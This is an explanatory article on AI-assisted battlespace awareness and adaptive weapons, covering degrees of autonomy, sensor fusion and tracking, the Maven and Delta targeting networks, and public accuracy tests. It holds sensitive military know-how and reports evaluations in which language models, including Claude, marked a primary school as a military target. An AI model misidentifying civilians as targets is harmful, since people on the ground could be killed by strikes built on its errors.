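# AI-enhanced battlespace awareness and weapons that adapt their strategy to maximise damage

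## What adaptive weapons are, and the degrees of adaptation

Battlespace awareness is knowledge of where forces, civilians and objects are in an area of fighting, what they are and what they are doing. Commanders once assembled this knowledge from scouts, maps and radio reports. Software now assembles much of it from cameras, radars and radio receivers, and some weapons carry some of that software on board. Such a weapon can use the information to change its target, or how it reaches the target, after launch. People call these weapons adaptive, but the term covers everything from a bomb with one backup target to a hypothetical weapon that repeatedly revises its whole plan to do as much damage as it can.

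### The steps of an attack

Software has advanced further at some steps of an attack than at others. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), written for the Lieber Institute by Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, lists the seven steps in NATO's sequence for targets that appear at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Five plainer words describe the same steps: find, identify, decide, strike and assess. Officers often call the sequence the kill chain, because a break at any link stops the attack.

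Finding means picking out something of interest from everything else in view. In *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, a paper for the Australian Defence College, Layton (2021) already rated machine learning as better and much faster than people at this when the background is cluttered. He added that an enemy can fool it.

The software identifies what it has found by comparing the sensor's readings with a stored description. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a weapon that circles over an area until a target appears), listens for radar emissions and checks each one against a library of hostile air-defence radars. People compiled that library, judged that such radars are lawful targets and set how close a match has to be. The SPICE-250, another Israeli weapon, uses images. Its software learns before the strike what a type of target looks like, then searches for it through the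 weapon's camera. Sari points out that whether an object is a lawful target depends on what it is and does in the war, while a camera records features such as shape, which are only proxies for that.

At the deciding step, people mostly use software for advice. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built and which runs Anthropic's language model Claude, helped US forces generate and rank targets during the 2026 war with Iran, according to the War on the Rocks commentary *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*. A person still approves each strike in arrangements like this, but Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional commission in September 2026 that a person with the final say may lack the time or information to use it. She said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that "the approval button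 alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

Software has steered missiles during strikes for decades. More recently, onboard software has also become able to choose the exact object to hit. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit* relays a New York Times investigation into a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Operators had directed the drone to the station, where software then appears to have picked out a particular object, probably propane tanks. The investigators worked from wreckage, which held a small commercial AI computer and what looked like visual-recognition software. Wreckage is good evidence of a weapon's capabilities but weaker evidence of what it did on a particular flight.

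In the last step, assessment, someone has to establish what the strike hit and decide whether to strike again. Software can help by comparing images from before and after the strike, but only if somebody gathers the information, and information about civilians is the hardest to get. A Pentagon inspector general's review, which Military Times also reported, found that funding had ended for a platform meant to manage data on civilian harm. This affects adaptation because a system can learn only from the results that people record.

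### Autonomous weapons, piloted drones and decision support

States negotiate on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty, through a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). In December 2025, after years of dispute, the group provisionally agreed on a definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon and other technology, which together can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The definition still applies if an operator set the target parameters beforehand, or if the user employs the weapon only to destroy objects or injure people. The Harpy therefore qualifies, even though it uses a preset target library.

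Other definitions emphasise the moment of activation. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 legal article, describes the predominant view as being that an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside all of these definitions because a pilot watches through its camera and chooses what to attack, even if software holds the aircraft steady or draws boxes around vehicles. A decision-support system such as Maven also falls outside them because it recommends targets or plans to people who decide on the attack. But the same recognition software can be used in both of these and in weapons that meet the definitions, and an aircraft can change category during a flight, as the Zaporizhzhia drone did if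 the investigators are right. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) published with commentary, is broader and also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions capable of automated target selection.

The CCW group changed its wording when it adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The components now need only be "operating together", whereas before they had to form a functionally integrated whole. The system must also now be *capable* of attacking "in a way that results in loss of life". The group's chair maintained that the change to "operating together" made no real difference, but Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Under the older wording, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery was plainly not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without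 it. In a modern network, one sensor may pick up a candidate target, a second node confirm it and a third fire, and the parts may swap roles between attacks. Sari argues that under the new wording any of these parts might count as a component of an autonomous weapon, and that it isn't always possible to tell in advance which ones will. If he is right, some of the equipment that supplies battlespace awareness becomes legally part of the weapon.

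The chair also recorded the group's understanding of a weapon that people aim at several targets at once. According to an automatic and unofficial United Nations transcript, a "specific group of targets" means a group that the attackers themselves have determined, such as one particular enemy formation. If people name only a category of targets and the system chooses which members to attack, the weapon remains within the definition.

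### Five degrees of adaptation

Autonomy concerns who picks the target. Adaptation concerns how far the plan can move after launch, and a weapon can have much of one and little of the other. The Harpy picks its own target but follows one unchanging routine. A cruise missile that works out a fresh route around air defences, towards a building that officers chose last week, adapts a good deal and picks nothing. It helps to tell apart five degrees:

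1. A fixed target. A crew fires a missile at one particular tank, and the missile hits that tank or misses.
2. A choice among approved plays, a play being a behaviour that people approve in advance and that the weapon may start when stated conditions hold. A glide bomb finds its first target gone and turns to the second on its list, much as in Golden Horde, a US Air Force programme of networked bombs.
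3. Replanning towards an objective within fixed mission parameters, the limits that people set beforehand on such things as target types, area, duration and number of engagements. Six munitions lose one of their number, and the other five share out the targets afresh to do the most damage they can within the same area and the same hour.
4. A learned policy fixed before deployment. Training, and not a programmer's hand, has produced the rule by which a drone dodges interceptors, and nobody alters that rule once the drone is in service.
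5. Learning in use. The drone's software rewrites that rule during the campaign, because the interceptors have begun to win.

The word "adaptive" applies to every degree except the fixed target. That is a pity, because different things go wrong at each.

Engineers can list and test every behaviour of a weapon that uses plays. The danger is that a mistaken identification will trigger a sound play against the wrong object. A weapon that replans has too many possible plans for anyone to inspect, so people approve an objective and a set of limits without ever seeing the plan itself. The plan will not account for a road that ambulances use unless the objective or one of the limits does.

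A learned policy adds a further difficulty because it has no written rule for testers to read. They can only try the weapon in many situations and hope that these resemble the war. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who works on military ethics, told the congressional commission that small changes in the inputs to statistical AI can produce very different outputs, and that it may be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. Such AI can still perform very well at a narrow task. Layton describes 2020 trials run by the US research agency DARPA, in which an AI program flying a simulated F-16 soundly beat a very experienced human pilot in several close-range dogfights. But success in a simulator gives little evidence of how the program would handle rain, jamming or an airliner in the combat area.

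Learning in use undermines testing because the weapon keeps changing after the testers have passed it. Governments have been most wary of this kind of adaptation. The GGE on LAWS text would have states ensure that the system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The clause covers only the parameters, so a weapon could still learn how to fly or hide within them, and the word "significantly" leaves room for small changes even to the parameters. Human Rights Watch (2026), commenting on the draft during the group's final session, described a stricter version, in which only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and urged states to keep it. Türkiye stated that September that it reads the group's terms on human control as allowing autonomous functions within parameters that a person has already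 authorised. On that reading, states could still use plays, replanning and learned policies, and perhaps some learning in use.

A real weapon may combine degrees of adaptation. A bomb that follows approved plays can still depend on a learned recogniser to detect when a play's conditions hold, which makes its choice of play as opaque as the recogniser, even though the plays themselves are listed.

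### Changes in flight and updates between missions

Much of what soldiers call adaptation is work that people do on machines between missions. In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article for the Australian Army's research centre, West, Keene and colleagues consider adaptation during contact with the enemy "unrealistic with current technology" and recommend changing machines between engagements instead. They want new software on deployed machines within 24 to 48 hours of a new observation. Their main example dates from mid-2022, when Russian troops adopted camouflage and decoys that confused the recognition software of small Ukrainian drones. Ukrainian soldiers sent fresh images to volunteer technicians, who retrained the model, and within days a patch let the drones find Russian positions again.

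In that story, people noticed the failure and retrained the model; the drones did not adapt themselves. This left time, however short, for someone to test the result, which is not possible when a weapon adapts in flight. Updates made by people also carry risks. West and colleagues warn that improvised patches may skip quality checks and leave one unit's drones behaving differently from another's. Under the GGE on LAWS text, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, and it is not obvious how a thorough review could be done in 24 hours.

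They are sceptical about adaptation in contact, but they use the word strictly, to mean creating or modifying an approach. They call choosing from a fixed menu mere flexibility, so a bomb that switches between plays counts only as flexible. Their doubt therefore applies to weapons that would invent new behaviour under fire, and hardly at all to the more modest degrees of adaptation.

### Three legal rules, and why destruction is not advantage

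The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, binds people and states, not machines. Three of its rules apply to any attack with an adaptive weapon.

Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attackers anticipate. Precautions in attack require them to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians as far as feasible. They must also attack the target that endangers civilians least when several would bring a similar military advantage.

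All three rules apply to the specific object under attack. Sari points out in the Lieber Institute article that even if mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, it must still be established that the vehicle the sensor has detected is a launcher. This makes it difficult to decide when to check that a strike is lawful if a weapon selects its own target, and more difficult if it can also change where it goes. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that users must be satisfied, when they activate the weapon, that every strike it might make will be lawful. Sari answers that nobody can verify an object before it has been detected, so the machine must do part of the checking after launch. He concedes that current systems are widely thought to be incapable of judging proportionality. A weapon can break off its attack whenever civilian harm looks possible, which is lawful and safe but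 makes the weapon much less useful.

Proportionality also depends on military advantage, which is what the attackers gain in the fighting. This often differs from the amount of destruction, such as the number of vehicles wrecked or buildings collapsed. Burning a column of decoys gives the attackers no advantage, and a bridge may be worth more to them standing if they hope to cross it next week. The Harpy breaks off its dive if the radar it is attacking stops transmitting. The radar is left undamaged, but it can't guide missiles while its crew keep it switched off, so the attackers may still have achieved their aim.

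## How sensor data become a picture of the battlefield

To avoid wasting missiles on decoys, attackers must tell them apart from real vehicles, and most of what they know about a distant vehicle comes from sensors. A radar measures the direction and distance of an echo, a camera records a grid of pixels, and a radio receiver picks up a transmission and a rough bearing. None of these readings directly identifies an object as a rocket launcher. Software combines them into one estimate of what is where. Engineers call this sensor fusion, or data fusion when it also includes written reports and databases.

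The JDL model is usually used to describe this process. *DF-DM* (2024) recounts that the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US military research group, introduced the model in 1987, and that a revision in 1999 gave it five levels, numbered 0 to 4. *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (2025) calls the model the de facto standard. *Reference Model of Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks for Predictive Situation Awareness* (2018) repeats its definition of data fusion as "the process of combining data or information to estimate or predict entity states". An entity may be a truck, a ship or a person, and its state includes where it is, how it is moving and what it is. Any estimate of that state has an error, and a commander needs to know how large the error is.

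### From an echo to a track

When an aircraft's radar scans a road with a truck driving along it, level 0 of the model deals with the raw signal. The radar receives echoes from trees, walls and rain as well as the truck, so engineers set a threshold of strength above which an echo counts as a detection. A low threshold catches faint vehicles but also lets in many echoes from rain, and a high one misses some trucks. Software usually discards echoes below the threshold, and later steps cannot recover them.

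Level 1 deals with objects. Its basic unit is the track, the system's running estimate of one object's position, movement and identity. *Using T-Norm Based Uncertainty Calculi in a Naval Situation Assessment Application* (2013) describes how the system first turns time-stamped reports into tracks, each following one object through one sensor. The system then combines tracks of the same ship, aircraft or tank from different sensors into a single record.

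When a new detection comes in, the software has to find the track it belongs to. It predicts where each known object should be by now, draws a zone around that position and considers only the detections inside the zone. This is easy with one truck on an empty road, but when two trucks meet at a junction, there are two ways to pair the two detections with the two tracks. The software can choose the closest fit at once, or keep both pairings open for a few seconds until later detections fit one better.

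Pairing sensor readings with the wrong tracks swaps the vehicles' identities. The track labelled "launcher" now follows a milk lorry, and the lorry's track follows the launcher. Nothing on the screen looks odd, because every later reading of the lorry fits its new track.

### The predict-and-correct cycle

Once the software has matched a reading to a track, it updates the track with a tracking filter. The best-known, the Kalman filter, repeatedly predicts where the object should be now, then corrects the prediction with the new reading.

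Suppose the filter estimates that the truck is at the 2,000-metre mark, moving at 10 metres per second. It predicts that the truck will be at 2,100 metres ten seconds later. The driver may brake or speed up before then, so the filter also widens its margin of error, say to 40 metres. The radar then gives a reading of 2,150 metres, with a typical error of 20 metres.

The filter compares the squares of the two margins to set the weight of the reading. That weight is 40² / (40² + 20²), or 0.8, so the filter moves its estimate four-fifths of the way from 2,100 to 2,150, which is 2,140. The new margin is about 18 metres, smaller than that of the prediction or the reading alone. Fusion is useful because it can combine two mediocre sources into a better estimate. The truck was also further along than expected, so the filter raises its estimate of the speed before it predicts again.

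If the truck enters a tunnel, the filter has nothing to correct with. It goes on predicting, and the margin grows with every cycle.

Tracking depends on a model of how the object moves. If the model assumes steady driving and the truck turns off the road, the filter may give its prediction too much weight and treat good readings as noise. It can then lose the truck while still reporting a small margin of error. Trackers for manoeuvring objects therefore often run several models at once, such as one for steady movement and one for a hard turn, and give more weight to whichever has recently predicted best.

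### From one vehicle to a group

Level 1 also includes classification, which means working out what an object is. A well-designed classifier gives a probability for each possibility, such as 60% launcher, 30% crane lorry and 10% bus. The track can help rule out some of these, because an object moving at 300 kilometres per hour is not a truck. *Multi-Sensor Data and Knowledge Fusion* (2020) criticises the JDL levels as too broad. Level 1 is a good example, since it covers matching, tracking and classification, which fail in different ways.

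Level 2 covers how objects relate to each other. Three launchers, a radar and a command vehicle, parked at certain distances from each other, probably make up a missile battery. Level 3 estimates how the battery could affect the mission, including what would happen if a convoy took a different road. These judgements depend heavily on assumptions about how the enemy behaves, and no sensor measures intentions. According to the naval paper, there is no agreed definition of situation assessment.

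The group an object belongs to can also change the estimate of what that object is. If four vehicles stand in a row beside a radar and three are launchers, the fourth is more likely to be one. This inference is often sound, but it would also make an ambulance parked there more likely to be mistaken for a launcher.

Level 4 manages the process itself, for instance by pointing a camera at the object whose identity is least certain. This makes good use of scarce sensors, but the picture is detailed only where somebody chose to look. Sensors assigned to find launchers collect little about families sheltering in a basement, and an officer can easily mistake an area with no data for one with no people. Later versions of the model add a Level 5 for the human user, which *Data Sensor Fusion In Digital Twin Technology For Enhanced Capabilities* (2025) describes as support for a person in the fusion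 loop.

### How much a second alert adds

A small calculation illustrates how much fusion can help with identification, and how it can mislead. Suppose 5 of the 100 vehicles in an area are launchers, and a sensor flags 90% of launchers but also 10% of other vehicles.

On average, the sensor will flag 4.5 of the 5 launchers and 9.5 of the 95 other vehicles. Only 4.5 of these 14 alerts are right, so a vehicle with one alert has a 32% chance of being a launcher, which is the figure the crew wants. It is this low because ordinary vehicles are so much more numerous than launchers. Many people would guess 90%, but that is the chance that a launcher sets off an alert.

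Suppose a second, equally accurate sensor checks the 14 flagged vehicles. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it will flag on average 4.05 of the 4.5 launchers and 0.95 of the 9.5 other vehicles. About four of the five vehicles flagged by both sensors (81%) are therefore launchers.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same results more quickly. The odds start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. An alert is nine times as likely from a launcher as from another vehicle, so each independent alert multiplies the odds by nine. The first raises them to 9 to 19, which is 32%, and the second to 81 to 19, which is 81%. If the second sensor instead examines the vehicle and doesn't flag it, the odds fall back to 1 to 19. A network that passes on only alerts will therefore make identifications look more certain than they are.

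But suppose the second sensor always gives the same answer as the first, perhaps because both run the same recognition software on the same video. It flags all 14 vehicles again, including the 9.5 that aren't launchers. The chance that a flagged vehicle is a launcher stays at 32%, because the second alert adds no information. A system that treats the two sensors as independent will still multiply the odds by nine and report 81%.

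Real pairs of sensors fall between these cases. Two different cameras may both mistake a painted plywood decoy for a launcher, while a camera and a radar are less likely to fail on the same object. To measure how often a pair fails together, testers have to run both sensors on the same vehicles and count the times both are wrong. The results may not hold in war, since an enemy has good reason to build decoys that fool both.

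Six munitions that share detections and run identical recognition software may provide little more independent evidence than one sensor viewing the scene from six angles. If they treat each other's detections as independent, they can all assign high confidence to the same mistake and divide up their attacks on that basis.

The result also depends on the starting figure, which is the proportion of vehicles in the area that are launchers. At a base where half the vehicles are launchers, a vehicle that triggers a single alert has a 90% chance of being one. On a motorway where one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher, the chance is less than 1%. Somebody has to estimate the starting figure, often from limited intelligence, and a weapon that flies from the base to the motorway needs a new estimate.

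### From a probability to a symbol

Commanders usually see the results as symbols on a map. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes public demonstrations by Palantir in which yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Such boxes are a sensible way to direct a busy person's attention, but a coloured box alone doesn't show whether a vehicle has a 32% or an 81% chance of being a launcher.

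The box also doesn't show what else the vehicle might be. A possible launcher calls for more caution if it might instead be an ambulance than if it might be a crane lorry, even when the chance of a launcher is the same. A single point on a map doesn't show the margin of error in the position either. The truck's margin is 18 metres, so it could be on the other side of a wall.

These losses compound when people or software reason from several symbols together. Suppose three symbols are labelled "launcher", each with an 81% chance of being right, and their errors are unrelated. The chance that all three are right is only 53%, and for ten such symbols it is 12%. An officer who takes the symbols as facts will infer a complete battery, as will Level 2 or Level 3 software that receives only the labels.

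Designers could show the probability, the alternatives, the margin and the source for every object, but a map with thousands of objects would become unreadable. A reasonable compromise is to keep the display simple and attach these details to each symbol, so that people can open them and other software can use them. This helps only if people have time to open the details before they approve a strike, and if the networks between the sensor and the map have passed them on.

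### Old data and false confirmation

A truck driving at 40 kilometres per hour can be 10 kilometres away after 15 minutes. The tracking filter allows for this by widening its margin of error, but a symbol placed on a map stays where it is until a person or a rule removes it. A rule that removes symbols too soon makes a launcher disappear from the map whenever it parks under trees, while one that waits too long fills the map with vehicles that left hours ago. A satellite image that arrives late can also pull a track back to where the truck used to be, if the software records when the report arrived instead of when the sensor took the reading.

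A building's entry in the battlefield picture is harder to keep accurate than a truck's, because a barracks that has become a clinic may look the same from above. Each new satellite image shows that the building is still there, so the entry looks up to date even though nobody has checked what the building is used for.

There is too much data to check by hand. Users add more than 8 million objects a month to the digital map of Delta, the Ukrainian military's shared battlefield system, according to defence ministry figures in *Over 6,600 enemy targets hit daily in DELTA combat system*, an article by the news site Censor.NET. That is roughly 270,000 a day.

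Shared networks also make it easy to count one report several times. Suppose a drone crew mistakes a crane lorry for a launcher and reports its position. A headquarters copies the report into an intelligence summary. A neighbouring brigade reads the summary and enters the launcher in its own system, with rounded coordinates and the current time. A radio operator also passes on the crew's original message. An analyst now has three reports from three sources, all within half an hour and in roughly the same place. In the example of the 100 vehicles, three independent alerts would make a launcher 97% likely, but these three all repeat the same crew's mistake and so support only 32%.

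Tracking filters have the same weakness. If the radar reading of 2,150 metres reaches the filter twice by different routes, the filter will shrink its margin from 18 metres to 13, although the real error is still about 18.

People can also be part of the loop. A box that software has drawn around a vehicle in a video may influence an analyst's judgment, so the analyst's agreement with the software is weaker evidence than agreement from someone who saw only the video.

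One remedy is to give every observation an identifier that stays with it, so that software counts it only once however many times it arrives. This fails when somebody retypes the report or when secrecy rules keep the source out of it. Another remedy is covariance intersection, a cautious fusion method that allows for two estimates sharing the same information. Given two estimates of the truck with margins of 18 metres each, it keeps the margin at 18, where ordinary fusion would cut it to 13. However, it wastes real evidence when the sensors are independent.

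### The American networks in 2026

The US military's plan for joining its sensors to its weapons is called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). In *Defense Command and Control* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, explains that CJADC2 is a concept rather than a single system. The Pentagon began the effort in 2019 to connect forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and to share data with allies. The Pentagon wants to replace what officers call "swivel chair" analysis, in which an analyst reads data from one system and types them into another. Retyping is slow, and the analyst can easily lose the time and source of a report.

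GAO found that the services were still pursuing their projects largely in isolation six years after the start. The Pentagon had no framework to guide spending or measure progress. Overly restrictive secrecy classifications were also hindering data sharing, and the officials GAO interviewed knew of nobody working on a solution. The Pentagon agreed fully with two of GAO's three recommendations and partly with the other, but GAO lists all three as open.

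Later evidence doesn't suggest that the systems have been fully integrated. In August 2026 a Pentagon official did not directly answer questions about how far integration had progressed across the military's commands, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Air Force folds 50 programs into $4.5B Megatron vehicle* reports that the Air Force is combining more than 50 programmes for its own battle network into one contract but has not yet made any awards, while the Army is pursuing a separate overhaul with the defence company Anduril.

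Maven is the part of the plan already in wide use. It began in 2017 as a project to label drone imagery and now combines object detections from drone video with satellite images, troop records and supply data (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Marine Corps describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated. Since 1 October 2026, the Corps has had its units give accounts to all authorised personnel. In November 2026, the Coast Guard included Maven in its plans (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

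On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. His memo made "AI-enabled decision-making" the cornerstone of CJADC2, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). In November the Pentagon gave the office that supports Maven a new name, the Super Intelligence Office, but existing programmes continued, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

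James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 people used Maven, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 active users in the spring, so the two counts probably measure different things. Neither shows how accurate the picture is, or how often users check the data behind a symbol before they act on it.

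A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a platform for sharing a picture and a platform for command and control are "two fundamentally different things". Maven's demonstrations already blur the distinction by including a tool that proposes weapons for targets. Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). But when the picture and the proposed strike appear on the same screen, a wrong symbol can lead to a mistaken attack with fewer people in between to notice the error.

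### NATO's Maven and Ukraine's Delta

NATO finalised its purchase of a version of Maven on 25 March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by NATO's communications agency, NCIA. *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, reports that the system reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026 and is cleared for NATO's classified network. The system can run AI models from different companies, including Mistral and Meta.

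Rozouvan omits the word "technical" in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, but the word matters. NATO's announcement says that the software met the requirements of its operational command and that the milestone "paves the way" for further use across subordinate headquarters. This is evidence that the system works and has clearance, but not that every headquarters has adopted it.

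Ukraine's Delta began because soldiers needed something better than paper maps. It started in 2015 as a small software project during the war in the Donbas, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«دلتا»... «العين الرقمية» لأوكرانيا في حربها التكنولوجية مع روسيا*, which relays a Le Monde investigation. About 20 developers worked on it before 2022, and at least 500 do now. Some 250,000 people use it. After Russia's full-scale invasion, the developers moved Delta to commercial data centres abroad to protect it from attacks on Ukraine's infrastructure and power grid.

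Delta includes a digital map, a messenger, video streaming and planning tools. LB.ua's *Німеччина першою отримає доступ до української системи DELTA* (2026) lists satellite images, radars, GPS trackers and intercepted radio traffic among its sources. The ministry also reports more than 75,000 video streams a day, in which an AI platform called Avengers can automatically detect targets. Another module, Mission Control, has replaced some paper reports on drone missions since early 2026, so attack results now go directly into the same system as the detections.

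In August 2025 Ukraine's then defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, ordered the military to use Delta at all levels and said it would become the sole source for data exchange, according to *DELTA system to be implemented at all levels of Defense Forces*. A single system should reduce double counting, because fewer people need to copy reports from one network to another. But it also spreads a false entry to everyone at once and leaves fewer separate records to check it against.

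Germany is due to become the first foreign country to use Delta. The German and Ukrainian defence ministers signed a letter of intent in Berlin in November 2026. Under its terms, Germany could adapt the software to its needs but would receive none of Ukraine's operational data, so the German military would have to build its picture from its own sensors. Before Germany gets access, the two governments must sign a separate agreement on the practical, technical and legal terms, according to Defence24's *Germany to be first to deploy Ukrainian combat system*.

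## How accurate machine recognition has been in tests and in war

Battlefield maps such as Delta and Maven depend on software that recognises objects in images, and little is publicly known about how often that software is right. Militaries rarely publish test results, partly because an enemy could use them. Most of the public evidence comes from remarks by officers, leaks to journalists and a few experiments by outsiders.

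"Accuracy" can also mean several things. A tester can measure what share of the real launchers the software found, or what share of its alerts were launchers. In the example of the 100 vehicles, the same sensor scored 90% on one measure and 32% on the other. A drone maker may instead measure what share of its drones hit the target the pilot chose, which has little to do with recognition. Readers can therefore rarely compare one published percentage with another.

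### The Air Force's 2021 test

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well in perfect conditions but much worse after "a subtle tweak". HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* explains that the program had learned to find a single missile from an oblique angle, and the testers then asked it to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. On the changed task, it was right about 25% of the time.

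The 90% in the headline was the program's confidence in its own answers. Simpson found that confidence more worrying than the low score. He called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, according to Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (2021).

A crew can work with a recogniser that is right a quarter of the time if it reports 25% confidence, because they will treat each alert as a hint. If the same recogniser reports 90%, it gives odds of 9 to 1 when the true odds are 1 to 3, which overstates them by a factor of 27. Fusion software that uses the figure without correcting it will carry the error into the track.

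The test is weak evidence of how accurate any other system is. The public accounts don't give the number of images or a human score on the same images. Military Times wrote in 2026 that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing an experiment.

### Maven and human analysts

Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the Maven software was right about 60% of the time, and only around 30% in snow.

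The corps had used such software for years. Bloomberg's article, excerpted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), describes a 2020 exercise in which a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The exercise is good evidence that the links between the image, the soldiers and the launcher worked, but it involved only one tank, so it can't show how often the program is right.

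If Maven "identifies" 60% of tanks, it misses 40%, but that figure doesn't measure how many tractors it labels as tanks. People probably also do worse in snow, but the comparison includes no figure for human accuracy in those conditions. People labelled at least 4 million images of military objects for Maven, according to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*, but even a set that large may contain few tanks under snow, so its size doesn't guarantee accuracy there.

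These figures are more than two years old, and image recognition has improved a good deal since. Later reporting on Maven tends to give other kinds of figures. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and on significantly more since. More sources may improve recognition, but the number of sources doesn't show how accurate it is.

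Maven was already in use for real strikes when Bloomberg's figures appeared. On the night of 2–3 February 2024 US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said computer vision had helped find them. According to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, this was the first time the US military had publicly said so about individual strikes. The Iraqi government said the strikes had hit members of its security forces and civilian sites. Moore's statement does not show whether the software made any of the mistakes that Iraq alleged.

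### Tests in 2025 and 2026

The Air Force's best-known recent figures concern planning. In a 2025 exercise called DASH-2, staff and software each planned how to strike a given set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but not all of the software's plans would have worked. Nobody can tell how much time the staff would have saved unless the Air Force also reports how many plans failed and how long people needed to find them.

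The newest recognition figures come from Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models. It asked general-purpose models to mark military targets in drone and satellite images, and published the results in November 2026. One set of satellite images showed part of Minab, a city in southern Iran, where a US strike on 28 February had hit a primary school beside a military compound.

Each model had 32 attempts at the satellite task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 22 of them, more than any other model, and OpenAI's models never did, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. When the researchers told the models that the task was part of a game, Claude marked the school 23 times, and three OpenAI models marked it 9, 11 and 13 times. The scene was the same, so the OpenAI models' earlier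 scores of zero are poor evidence that they had recognised a school.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* describes a test that counted a model's answer as an error if its box covered the school or its marked point fell within the school's outline. The images, from 2024 and 2025, showed the wall that had separated the school from the compound for years, so the result is a serious warning about using such models to pick out targets. But 32 attempts at one site measure how consistently a model answers there, not its error rate across a country, and most of the drone images in the other tests were synthetic.

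Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) states that the researchers did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or performance in real US military workflows. They also lacked access to the model versions that companies tailor for government. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point about the test's limits, but also said that today's most advanced systems aren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

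### Unfamiliar conditions and deception

Recognition software learns from labelled examples which patterns of pixels go with which labels. If most of the tanks in the examples stand on sand in bright sunshine, the software may come to rely on a dark shape with a sharp shadow. It may then do worse when snow covers the shape or cloud removes the shadow. Fog, smoke and darkness cause similar trouble. The software also learns from the background, so if it was trained in a desert it may do badly among hedges and barns.

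New or modified equipment is even harder to recognise. Crews weld cages and screens onto their vehicles, and after a year of war a tank may look quite unlike the tanks in the training examples. A classifier with a fixed list of labels has to divide its probability among them, so it identifies a vehicle that isn't on the list as the listed type it most resembles. Designers can add a category for unknown objects, but they then have to decide how strange an object must look before it belongs there.

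More training data would help with all of this, but it isn't easy to get. According to Slashdot's extract from the Defense One article, a military may have a great deal of one type of data, such as overhead imagery, and very little of any other. It often has the fewest examples of the conditions it will face in its next war.

Recognition can also fail when an object behaves in a way the designers didn't expect. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The soldiers followed the system's recommendation to fire, and both of the jet's crew died. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that a Royal Air Force inquiry found several causes, including how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing and the Tornado's failure to broadcast its identity.

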